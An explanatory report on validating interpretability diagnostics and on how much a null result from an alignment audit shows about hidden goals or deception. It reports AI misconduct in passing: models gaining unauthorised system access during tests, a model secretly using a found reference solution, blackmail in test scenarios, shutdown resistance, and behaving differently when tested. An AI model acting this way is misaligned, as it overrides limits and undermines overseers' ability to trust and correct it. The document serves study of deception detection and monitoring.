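A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. For concepts that these SAEs could at least partly represent, probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its usual setting of ten features, but 0.42 for concepts too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a sound test should show no relationship. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 when removing ten features but −0.64 when removing 500. Chanin then built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR.

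With 16 features, probing was too easy a test to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Its accuracy on single known features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The last part of the audit followed SAEs during training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants from noise with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For nine scores, each seed gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen more or less at random.

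Chanin could not check the automatic description or causal editing tests against known features, because both tests need real text and a real language model. Their low noise therefore doesn't show that they are valid.

### How reliable are description scores for single features?

Chanin's table gives automatic descriptions a small error, but that is the error of an average over many features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at whether individual features keep their scores when a researcher changes one part of the procedure. They used the intraclass correlation:

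ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and 0 means the differences between features' scores are all noise, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. The metrics tested besides fuzzing were simulation, which predicts a feature's strength at each token; detection, which predicts which texts activate the feature; and purity, which measures whether the feature's strongest activations fit the description. The table shows the ICCs for Pythia-160M.

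| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The mean detection score varied little across the four collections of texts, from 0.655 to 0.688. But for every metric except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. The averages don't show that the choice of "most interpretable" features for closer study depends largely on the sample.

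Scores should depend partly on the text collection, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the low agreement between two collections of general web text, or between random samples from one collection. The random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

Averaging over samples helps when there is some signal. If the errors are independent, averaging about 14 samples would raise detection's ICC from 0.18 to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. Averaging would not help simulation or purity, whose ICCs are about zero.

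Fuzzing was also the main score in Heap and colleagues' work on random transformers. But they compared averages, so their result doesn't depend on the scores of single features, and detection gave similar results.

### Control tasks and randomised saliency maps

The idea of testing a method where it should fail is older than SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights must change the explanation. The researchers therefore randomised a network's weights, layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps before and after. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM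 among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check may depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, so scores of 97% and 92% give a selectivity of 5 points. In one comparison, probes on a layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but were much more selective.

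*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language by giving each word one fixed label, which may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes used representations from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the representation, although it was meant to measure only the probe.

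### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the full model.
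- Minimality: removing any connection changes the circuit's performance more than removing a useless one. To get examples of useless connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that had been built by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
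| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (naming a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests. For two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

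In each of these tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when there is too little evidence against it. A pass on a small set of prompts would therefore mean very little. Shi and colleagues also describe a sufficiency test that instead requires evidence in the circuit's favor. To pass, the circuit has to be more faithful to the model than a chosen share of random circuits. They report that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks, but this comparison is less demanding when the random circuits are small, because small ones are easy to beat.

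### Calibrating a diagnostic

The same four steps work for nearly any diagnostic:

1. Build a null that removes what the claim is about and keeps everything else.
2. Run the whole procedure on many null cases and record the spread of scores.
3. Set the threshold from that spread before looking at the real result.
4. Plant a known structure in the null data and count how often the diagnostic finds it.

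The right null depends on the claim being tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test whether a direction encodes a cue in the prompt. Shuffling the labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. A random direction with the same covariance as the activations shows whether any typical direction would produce the same effect. Randomizing the model's weights, as in the BERT experiment, shows what training contributed.

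The second step has to include any search the method performs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, and found a difference of 31.55. Because this is the largest difference across features, it should be compared with the largest difference after shuffling the labels, not with the difference for a typical feature. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies the same rule to a longer search, repeating every shortlist, threshold and stopping rule in each null run. It also warns that beating the null does not prove that a mechanism is unique or that its label is correct.

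A researcher could use these steps to set the missing threshold for a contrastive spectrum. Suppose the spectrum's highest ratio is 1.60. The researcher computes 99 null spectra from randomly re-paired sentences and records the highest ratio in each. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the real spectrum's highest ratio must exceed the fifth-highest of these 99 values. If that value is 1.43, the contrast passes.

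The researcher then adds an artificial contrast to the re-paired data at several strengths. The contrast might push the ratio above 1.43 in 95% of trials when it accounts for a tenth of the variance, but in only 15% when it accounts for a hundredth. Then a ratio below 1.43 on real data would be good evidence against a contrast of the larger size, but very little against one of the smaller size.

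## When a null result supports the claim that a concept is absent

Planting a known structure in null data, as in the last example, gives a method's detection rate, the share of cases in which it finds something that is there. The higher this rate, the more strongly a null result supports the claim that a concept is absent. If a developer reports "we looked for deception and did not find it", this is good evidence of absence only if the search would usually have found deception had it been present.

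The report is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model has no concept of deception, which is almost certainly false of any language model that can write a story about a liar. It could also mean that the model did not deceive anyone in the conversations the researchers examined, or that it has no hidden goal that would lead it to deceive people later. The calculations below are about a hidden goal.

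### What Bayes' rule says about a null result

Let p be the probability of a hidden goal before an audit, d the audit's detection rate, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of models without a hidden goal that it flags anyway. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(hidden goal) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 models had a hidden goal, an audit with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would miss 40 of them and correctly pass 855 of the other 900. So 40 of the 895 models that passed, or 4.5%, would have a hidden goal. With a detection rate of 95%, 5 of the 860 models that passed would have one, or 0.6%.

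An audit that is no better than chance flags 5% of the models whether or not they have a hidden goal. It passes 950 of the 1,000 models, and 95 of those have a hidden goal, which is 10%, the same share as before the audit. The table shows the probability of a hidden goal after a null result, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Probability before the audit | Detection rate 5% (chance) | 13% | 60% | 95% |
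|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 30% | 5% |

Diagnostics matter here because they can show which column applies. Suppose half of all runs work and detect 95% of hidden goals, while the other half fail and do no better than chance. A researcher who can't tell them apart has an overall detection rate of 50%, and a null result leaves a probability of 5.5%. If a diagnostic reliably identifies the failed runs, a null result leaves 0.6% after a working run and 10% after a failed one. A null result from a run that its own diagnostic marks as failed should therefore change nothing. (This assumes that hidden goals don't make the method more likely to fail. If they did, a failed run would be weak evidence of a hidden goal.)

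Two null results are stronger evidence of absence than one only if the audits have different weaknesses. If two audits each detect 60% of hidden goals and their errors are independent, null results from both reduce the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 1.9%. If both rely on the same incomplete SAE dictionary and miss the same goals, the probability stays at about 4.5%, the same as after one null result.

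### Where detection rates come from

To measure a detection rate, researchers need positive controls, cases where they know the concept is present. They can add a known direction to a model's activations, fine-tune a model to keep a secret word, or train one to pursue a hidden goal. Controls sometimes show that a method is much weaker than it looks, as Dingeto found when testing individual claims in text explanations.

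Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several projects with models of this kind. In March 2025, the company trained a language model to have a hidden objective, in order to study how well auditors could find it. A January 2026 study tested whether Anthropic's pre-deployment audits would catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. AuditBench, released in March 2026, contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

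In the 2025 exercise, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Three successes in four independent trials would be compatible with any detection rate from 19% to 99%. The teams also had different resources, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The exercise showed that auditors can find a hidden objective but did not give a usable detection rate.

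Automated audits are easier to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an NLA, and the agents found a hidden motive in roughly 13% of attempts. A null result from a single attempt would therefore only reduce a 10% probability that such a motive is present to about 9%.

Repeated attempts could help. If they were independent, 20 attempts with a 13% chance each would find the motive at least once 94% of the time. But attempts on the same model with the same NLA may fail for the same reason, so a researcher would have to measure the detection rate for all 20 together. Repetition would also produce more false alarms: with a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, 20 independent attempts would raise at least one for 64% of the models without a hidden motive.

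The number of controls limits how high a detection rate a researcher can claim. If an audit finds the hidden behaviour in all n control models, the lower 95% confidence limit on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). AuditBench has 56 models, so a perfect score on it would give a lower limit of 94.8%, or less if the models are too similar to count as 56 independent tests. For a null result to reduce the probability that a behaviour is present from 10% to 0.1%, the detection rate would have to be 99.1%, and demonstrating that rate would take about 350 controls without a miss.

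### Planted and naturally arising traits

A detection rate measured on planted goals applies to natural ones only if both kinds are equally easy to find. Planted goals may be easier. Researchers usually plant a trait they can describe in a sentence, and training a model on one narrow trait may leave an unusually strong trace in its activations. Auditors who know there is something to find may also search longer. A natural trait could be vaguer, and could appear only in situations nobody thought to test. A model that can mislead the audit would lower the detection rate further.

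Planted traits can also make a method look worse than it is. According to Anthropic, training a model on synthetic documents only sometimes implants a genuine belief. If an auditor finds nothing after an unsuccessful implant, counting that as a miss would understate the detection rate. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the planted trait affects the model.

The gap between detection rates for planted and natural traits is hard to measure because measuring it requires natural cases with a known answer. If an audit finds 95% of planted goals but only 60% of natural ones, the probability that a natural goal is present after a null result is 4.5%, rather than the 0.6% implied by the planted-goal rate.

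Incidents can supply a few natural cases. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The incidents therefore show that finding a trait in tests may not reveal how much harm it can cause, but they don't show that the company's audits failed to detect the traits. Incidents are also a biased sample because they include only traits whose effects people noticed.

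### Gaps in coverage

A method can't detect a concept it has no way to express. In 2024, Anthropic researchers confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest SAE dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. A researcher who searched the dictionary for a missing borough might have concluded that the model didn't know it.

If a hidden goal had the same 60% chance of having its own feature, even a perfect search of the dictionary would detect it only 60% of the time. In the 2024 study, concepts that were rare in the training data were less likely to have a feature. Deception is a common subject, so a large dictionary probably has features for it, but a model's particular hidden goal might be much rarer. A feature for deception could also be active because the model is reading a crime novel, so neither its presence nor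 its activity would show that the model is deceiving anyone.

Newer work points to the same problem. In Song and colleagues' study, rarely active features were much less consistent from one SAE to another than common ones, so whether a rare concept gets a feature may depend on the random seed. NLAs have no fixed dictionary, but their explanations can also leave things out, as they did with the hints in Denamganaï's experiment. A researcher who had only those explanations might have concluded that the hints played no part.

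Probes cover only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes probes for concepts such as dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested, which the company ran on every transcript for most of the model's post-training. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had found a task's reference solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. The discovery was useful, but nobody could have estimated in advance how often a boredom probe detects reward hacking, so a null result from that probe would be almost no evidence that reward hacking was absent.

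The choice of conversations also limits coverage. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training, and other Claude models summarised them and rated how concerning they were. The review found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. If 300,000 independent transcripts contain no instance of a behaviour, and the review would have caught any, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 1 in 100,000. If the review catches only a tenth of instances, the limit rises to about 1 in 10,000. Both limits apply only to situations like those in training, and a widely used model may have millions of conversations in other situations.

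Some methods described earlier prove a bound on what they have missed instead of estimating a detection rate, but none can be applied to a goal as loosely defined as deceiving the user.

### Nanda's argument and the replies

One argument for using interpretability to find deceptive AI is that a capable deceptive model could give examiners the answers they want in behavioural tests, but faking its internal computations seems harder. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that better interpretability could make developers much better at setting bounds on a model's possible errors.

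Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that year that interpretability is unlikely to become a highly reliable way to find deception in superintelligent AI. Nanda had believed it could, but came to think that this view holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. SAEs and similar tools have errors and miss features, and researchers have no known right answers to measure progress against. Models seem to contain clean structures as well as a long tail of special rules and half-learned behaviours. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure.

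Proving a negative is also hard. Researchers can look for evidence of deception, but they don't know whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule it out. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and thinks failing to demonstrate it tells us little.

By Bayes' rule, when detection rates are modest, finding evidence of a hidden goal changes the odds of one more than finding nothing does. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, finding evidence multiplies the odds by 12, which raises a probability of 10% to 57%. Finding nothing divides the odds by only 2.4. With a detection rate of 95% and the same false-alarm rate, either result changes the odds by a factor of 19. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether detection rates for new and more capable models will ever be that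 high, and whether anyone could show it.

One reply to Nanda is that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the remainder, where deception might be hidden. Nanda agreed that this might help in principle but doubted it was practical. An SAE's reconstruction can carry information that its feature descriptions leave out, for instance in the exact strengths of the features. Another participant added that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered.

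Another reply cited linear probes from the safety organisation Apollo Research that reportedly detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda said probes might exceed 99% in well-studied settings, but that it would be shocking if they did so in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. This is the same problem as the gap between planted and natural traits, since the accuracy was measured on cases that the researchers already knew how to label.

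Some defenders accept a weaker standard. They argue that a nearly aligned model will tend either to help its developers align its successor or to deceive them, so developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. A tool that misses many individual cases could still show this trend, as long as its detection rate stays about the same from one model to the next. The argument also assumes that these are the only two outcomes, which is uncertain.

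If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every behavioural test, the answers alone can't distinguish them. Internal evidence might, even if it is unreliable. Nanda's proposal leaves room for such evidence because it combines several imperfect defences. Probes that use little compute could run on every conversation and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they detect something. They would add information as long as they don't make the same mistakes as the other methods. Nanda presents all this as an uncertain forecast about human research, and doesn't claim to know what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

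### How Anthropic words its findings

Anthropic's recent reports usually report a null result together with the method that produced it. The Mythos 5 system card states that automated monitoring "did not surface any instance" of long-horizon strategic deception, which is a narrower claim than that the model never engages in it. Anthropic also changed the model's activations to try to reduce its awareness of being tested, and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. It concludes that this awareness is unlikely to be hiding egregious misalignment "in the kinds of setting that our testing focuses on".

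Before publication, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that the null findings were "scoped to the methods that produced them". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but a little too positive in tone. The card also does not treat positive findings from NLAs as reliable readouts of a model's thoughts.

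The wording "did not surface any instance" avoids overstatement, but it leaves out how often the same monitoring finds deception when it is there. A reader would need that detection rate to work out how far the null result should lower the probability of deception.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, combines null results with other evidence. It calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and gives four reasons:

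- experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely;
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely;
- the training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it;
- it is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the first three reasons concern the prior probability, and the last concerns the null result. Together they could justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but they may not be independent. If auditors missed something in earlier models, experience with those models would make the prior too low, and the same blind spot would make the new null result seem like stronger evidence than it is. The report lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects.

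In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. When the starting probability is higher, the same null result leaves more risk, as the table above shows.

Numerical scores can blur the difference between finding nothing and finding weak evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Mythos 5.2 scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs in the model's activations that it thinks it is being tested. A score of 1 means that the readouts contain no such sign, though they cover only what the tools could read. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or has no connection to what the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean that the awareness affects a specific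 choice. The card reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The other 57% are not all null results, because they include those that scored 2 to 5.

The company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a search of its written reasoning could miss more.

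Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

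## What may be claimed when the explanation is not unique

Researchers can claim too much when a search succeeds, because it may have found one of many explanations that fit. A researcher who finds a direction that affects refusal might write "changing this direction changes refusal" or "this is the refusal mechanism". The experiment may support only the first, weaker claim.

Researchers disagree about how much non-uniqueness matters. Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers making a claim should state its estimand, the interventions that support it and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges a method by whether it works on a useful task, and has found that very incomplete understanding can be enough. The positions conflict less than they seem to, because only some tasks need a unique explanation.

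### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder with a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal.

| Rung | Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse. | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
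| Intervention | Changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses. | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the refusal, a particular change would have made the model refuse. | The change would have caused refusal in this case. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

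Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't support a stronger one. For example, a probe might predict refusal even if the activations it uses don't cause the refusal, because an earlier layer represents something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both. Changing the activations can test this possibility, but more probing of the same kind can't.

An average effect also doesn't determine the effect in individual cases. Suppose a model refuses 10% of a set of jailbreak prompts, and 60% of a similar set when researchers add a steering vector. If the vector never turns a refusal into compliance, it stops 50 of every 90 jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed, or 56%. If it turns every existing refusal into compliance, it stops 60 of every 90, or 67%.

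Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for this example, because researchers can run the same prompt with and without the vector, using the same random draws for each word. It is harder to tell whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers would have to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

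Stronger evidence for an explanation doesn't make it unique. Suppose components A and B can each produce an answer alone. Restoring A's normal activation in a corrupted run recovers the answer, so A is sufficient. Corrupting A in a normal run leaves the answer unchanged because B still produces it, so A isn't necessary. A researcher who ran only the first test might call A "the mechanism" and never look for B.

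### The case for stating assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise their view as "validation is not identification". A good score shows what happened in an experiment, but a causal conclusion also depends on assumptions about why it happened. For activation patching, they list three:

- the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour;
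- patching doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant;
- the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

The three-unit network in Makelov and colleagues' work breaks the second assumption, yet its patching score is perfect.

For Joshi and colleagues, the practical benefit of stating assumptions is knowing when a result will stop holding. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. When an assumption is stated, users know what to check before relying on the result and what failure to expect if the assumption is false. Success on a task is weaker guidance, because an explanation can succeed there for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. It supports a wider claim only if the task rules out such explanations.

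### What papers disclose

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of 47% to 54% of them suggested a higher rung than the method could support. An example is saying that a model "encodes" a concept on the evidence of a probe. The range depends on how they treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so the lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overclaiming.

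Language models assigned the labels, with some human checks, and when seven models repeated the labelling, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The audit also counted "may encode" as "encodes", which it placed on the top rung, although Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand papers, not of how many findings are wrong.

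Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions in ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score where they should have stated their assumptions.

They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders read only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes from the ten papers, which are too few and too deliberately chosen to give a rate for the field. In the larger audit, between 19 and 26 of the 30 abstracts used a validation score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

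Their proposed norm asks authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in the main text, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

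This norm follows econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Stating them hasn't ended disputes over causes, but it lets critics argue about a specific assumption. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues adds two items that matter when an explanation is not unique: the alternatives the evidence doesn't exclude, and the models, tasks and inputs the claim covers.

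### The case for judging by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, opens with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The audit could still reveal a problem even though the researchers understood little of how the model recognised tests and other vectors might have worked equally well.

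The team recommends choosing a goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. They also recommend trying simple methods, such as prompting and probing, before complicated ones. They would judge even an attempt to reverse-engineer a whole network by its results on tasks rather than its reconstruction error.

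This view comes partly from disappointment with SAEs. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve reconstruction, and learned more from tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team had also predicted that probes using a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

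The pragmatic approach still has a place for explanations if they make predictions. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, deleting it should make the model comply with harmful requests. In one case, the team investigated why a Gemini model resisted being shut down, and stopped when a simple explanation passed this kind of test. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and when the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

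But the Sonnet audit also illustrates the risk that worries Joshi and colleagues. Several steering vectors stopped the model from writing that it was being tested without causing it to blackmail anyone in a test scenario. Another, which steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, increased blackmail. Vectors that look equivalent by one measure can therefore lead auditors to opposite conclusions about safety. The increase could also be a side effect of steering, a difficulty that the Google DeepMind team acknowledges. The 8% figure reflects how the model would behave outside a test only if the vector changed its awareness of being tested and little else that mattered.

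Another criticism, from a comment on the same post, is that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that scientists can rarely predict their uses. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way but thinks too many already do. Lindsey says Anthropic's near-term safety work includes investigating what a model was "thinking" during real incidents and which circumstances led to its decisions. These questions concern what would have happened in a particular case under different circumstances, so practical work can require evidence from the top rung.

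### When non-uniqueness matters

Joshi and colleagues also accept that tasks differ in what they require. For instance, steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires finding its individual parts.

A monitor needs only one direction that works on the inputs it will meet. Suppose a model stores a concept in two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every tested input. A detector can combine them in any proportion t:

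score = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₂

As long as x₁ and x₂ are equal, the score is the same for every t. The detector is not unique, but the choice of detector does not affect the monitor.

Removing a capability requires finding every route to it. Deleting x₁ leaves the concept in x₂, and a detector that reads only x₁ would wrongly indicate success. Linear classifiers similarly missed the gender information that remained after INLP. A claim that a capability is gone therefore needs evidence about undiscovered routes, such as a bound or a search with a high detection rate.

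A researcher can say "this is the mechanism" only after ruling out every explanation that differs from it in more than trivial details, such as how the features are numbered. The study of GPT-2 circuits and the EU's AI Act showed that this is a problem for a company that has to file a single description of how its model works. The company could instead report what all the known explanations share.

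Explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on new ones. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the score is 2t − 1, so the detector that reads only x₁ gives 1 and the one that reads only x₂ gives −1. Inputs on which the detectors disagree are the best test of which one is right.

Researchers can find such inputs without labels by running both detectors on a million conversations and looking for disagreements. If there are 200, they can label just those. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only 0.2 of them on average, so ordinary testing would probably miss the difference. If the detectors never disagree on realistic inputs, it hardly matters which one a monitor uses, but they could both be wrong, so labelled tests are still needed.

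Researchers can test rival explanations of a behaviour by looking for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The model may have treated the wrong answer as true in this context, or something may have prevented it from selecting an answer it still represented as correct.

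In the study, features detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy. We would expect this if the model still had access to the correct answer. The result doesn't show that the refusal feature is the only possible place to intervene, or explain the remaining errors.

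When no available test can distinguish between the explanations, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends presenting the result as bounded evidence, stating what it excludes and what remains compatible with it.

### The strongest claim for each outcome

The table below gives the strongest claim each diagnostic outcome permits. "Isolated" means that a single result stands out from a suitable null, recurs when researchers repeat the analysis, and has no known rival. The claims about editing also require an intervention.

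| Outcome | Monitoring | Editing | Explaining | Ruling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | This detects the concept on inputs like those tested. | Changing this has the measured effect under the tested conditions. | This explanation fits, and the searches described found no rival. | The concept is probably inactive on this input, given the measured miss rate. |
| Entangled | An alarm means that this concept or another in the mixture is active. | The edit has the intended effect and the measured side effects. | The mixture affects the behaviour. | No claim, because another concept could cancel the signal. |
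| Non-unique | This detector works on inputs like those tested. | This edit has the measured effect, but other routes may remain. | The known explanations have these parts in common. | The known explanations all exclude this. |
| Absent | This method provides no detector. | This method provides nothing to edit. | The method found no explanation that uses this concept. | The concept is less likely to be present in a form the method can detect. |
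| Run failed | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |

Non-uniqueness limits claims least in monitoring, where the permitted claim is the same as for an isolated result. It limits them most in explaining, because an explanation that nobody has found might lack even the parts that all the known ones share. A claim to have removed a capability belongs in the last column, since removal means that no route to the capability remains.

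If a method does not find a concept, its detection rate determines, by Bayes' rule, how much less likely it is that the concept is present. A direction from a failed run could still be a useful detector on labelled data, but the evidence for that would come from the labels, not from the method's own diagnostics.

### Would reporting rules burden a young field?

Interpretability is changing quickly, and strict rules could discourage unusual work or entrench today's assumptions. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, agree that informal exploration suited the field at first, but think it now has enough experience to set minimum standards. They cite the two rival explanations of networks that combine reorderings of objects. Both had passed peer review, but because their methods differed, they could not be compared until a third paper reconciled them.

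Biologists faced a similar problem with experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, and agreed on the minimum information each report must contain. Lan and colleagues want interpretability standards to stay open to revision and to be only one part of judging a study, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

Lin and Liu reply that their norm prescribes no particular statistical framework and applies only to causal claims. Authors can therefore avoid testing anything by replacing "mediates" with "is associated with", though readers would still benefit from the more accurate wording. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors could copy out standard assumptions without thinking, so they want reviewers to check that the tests are real.

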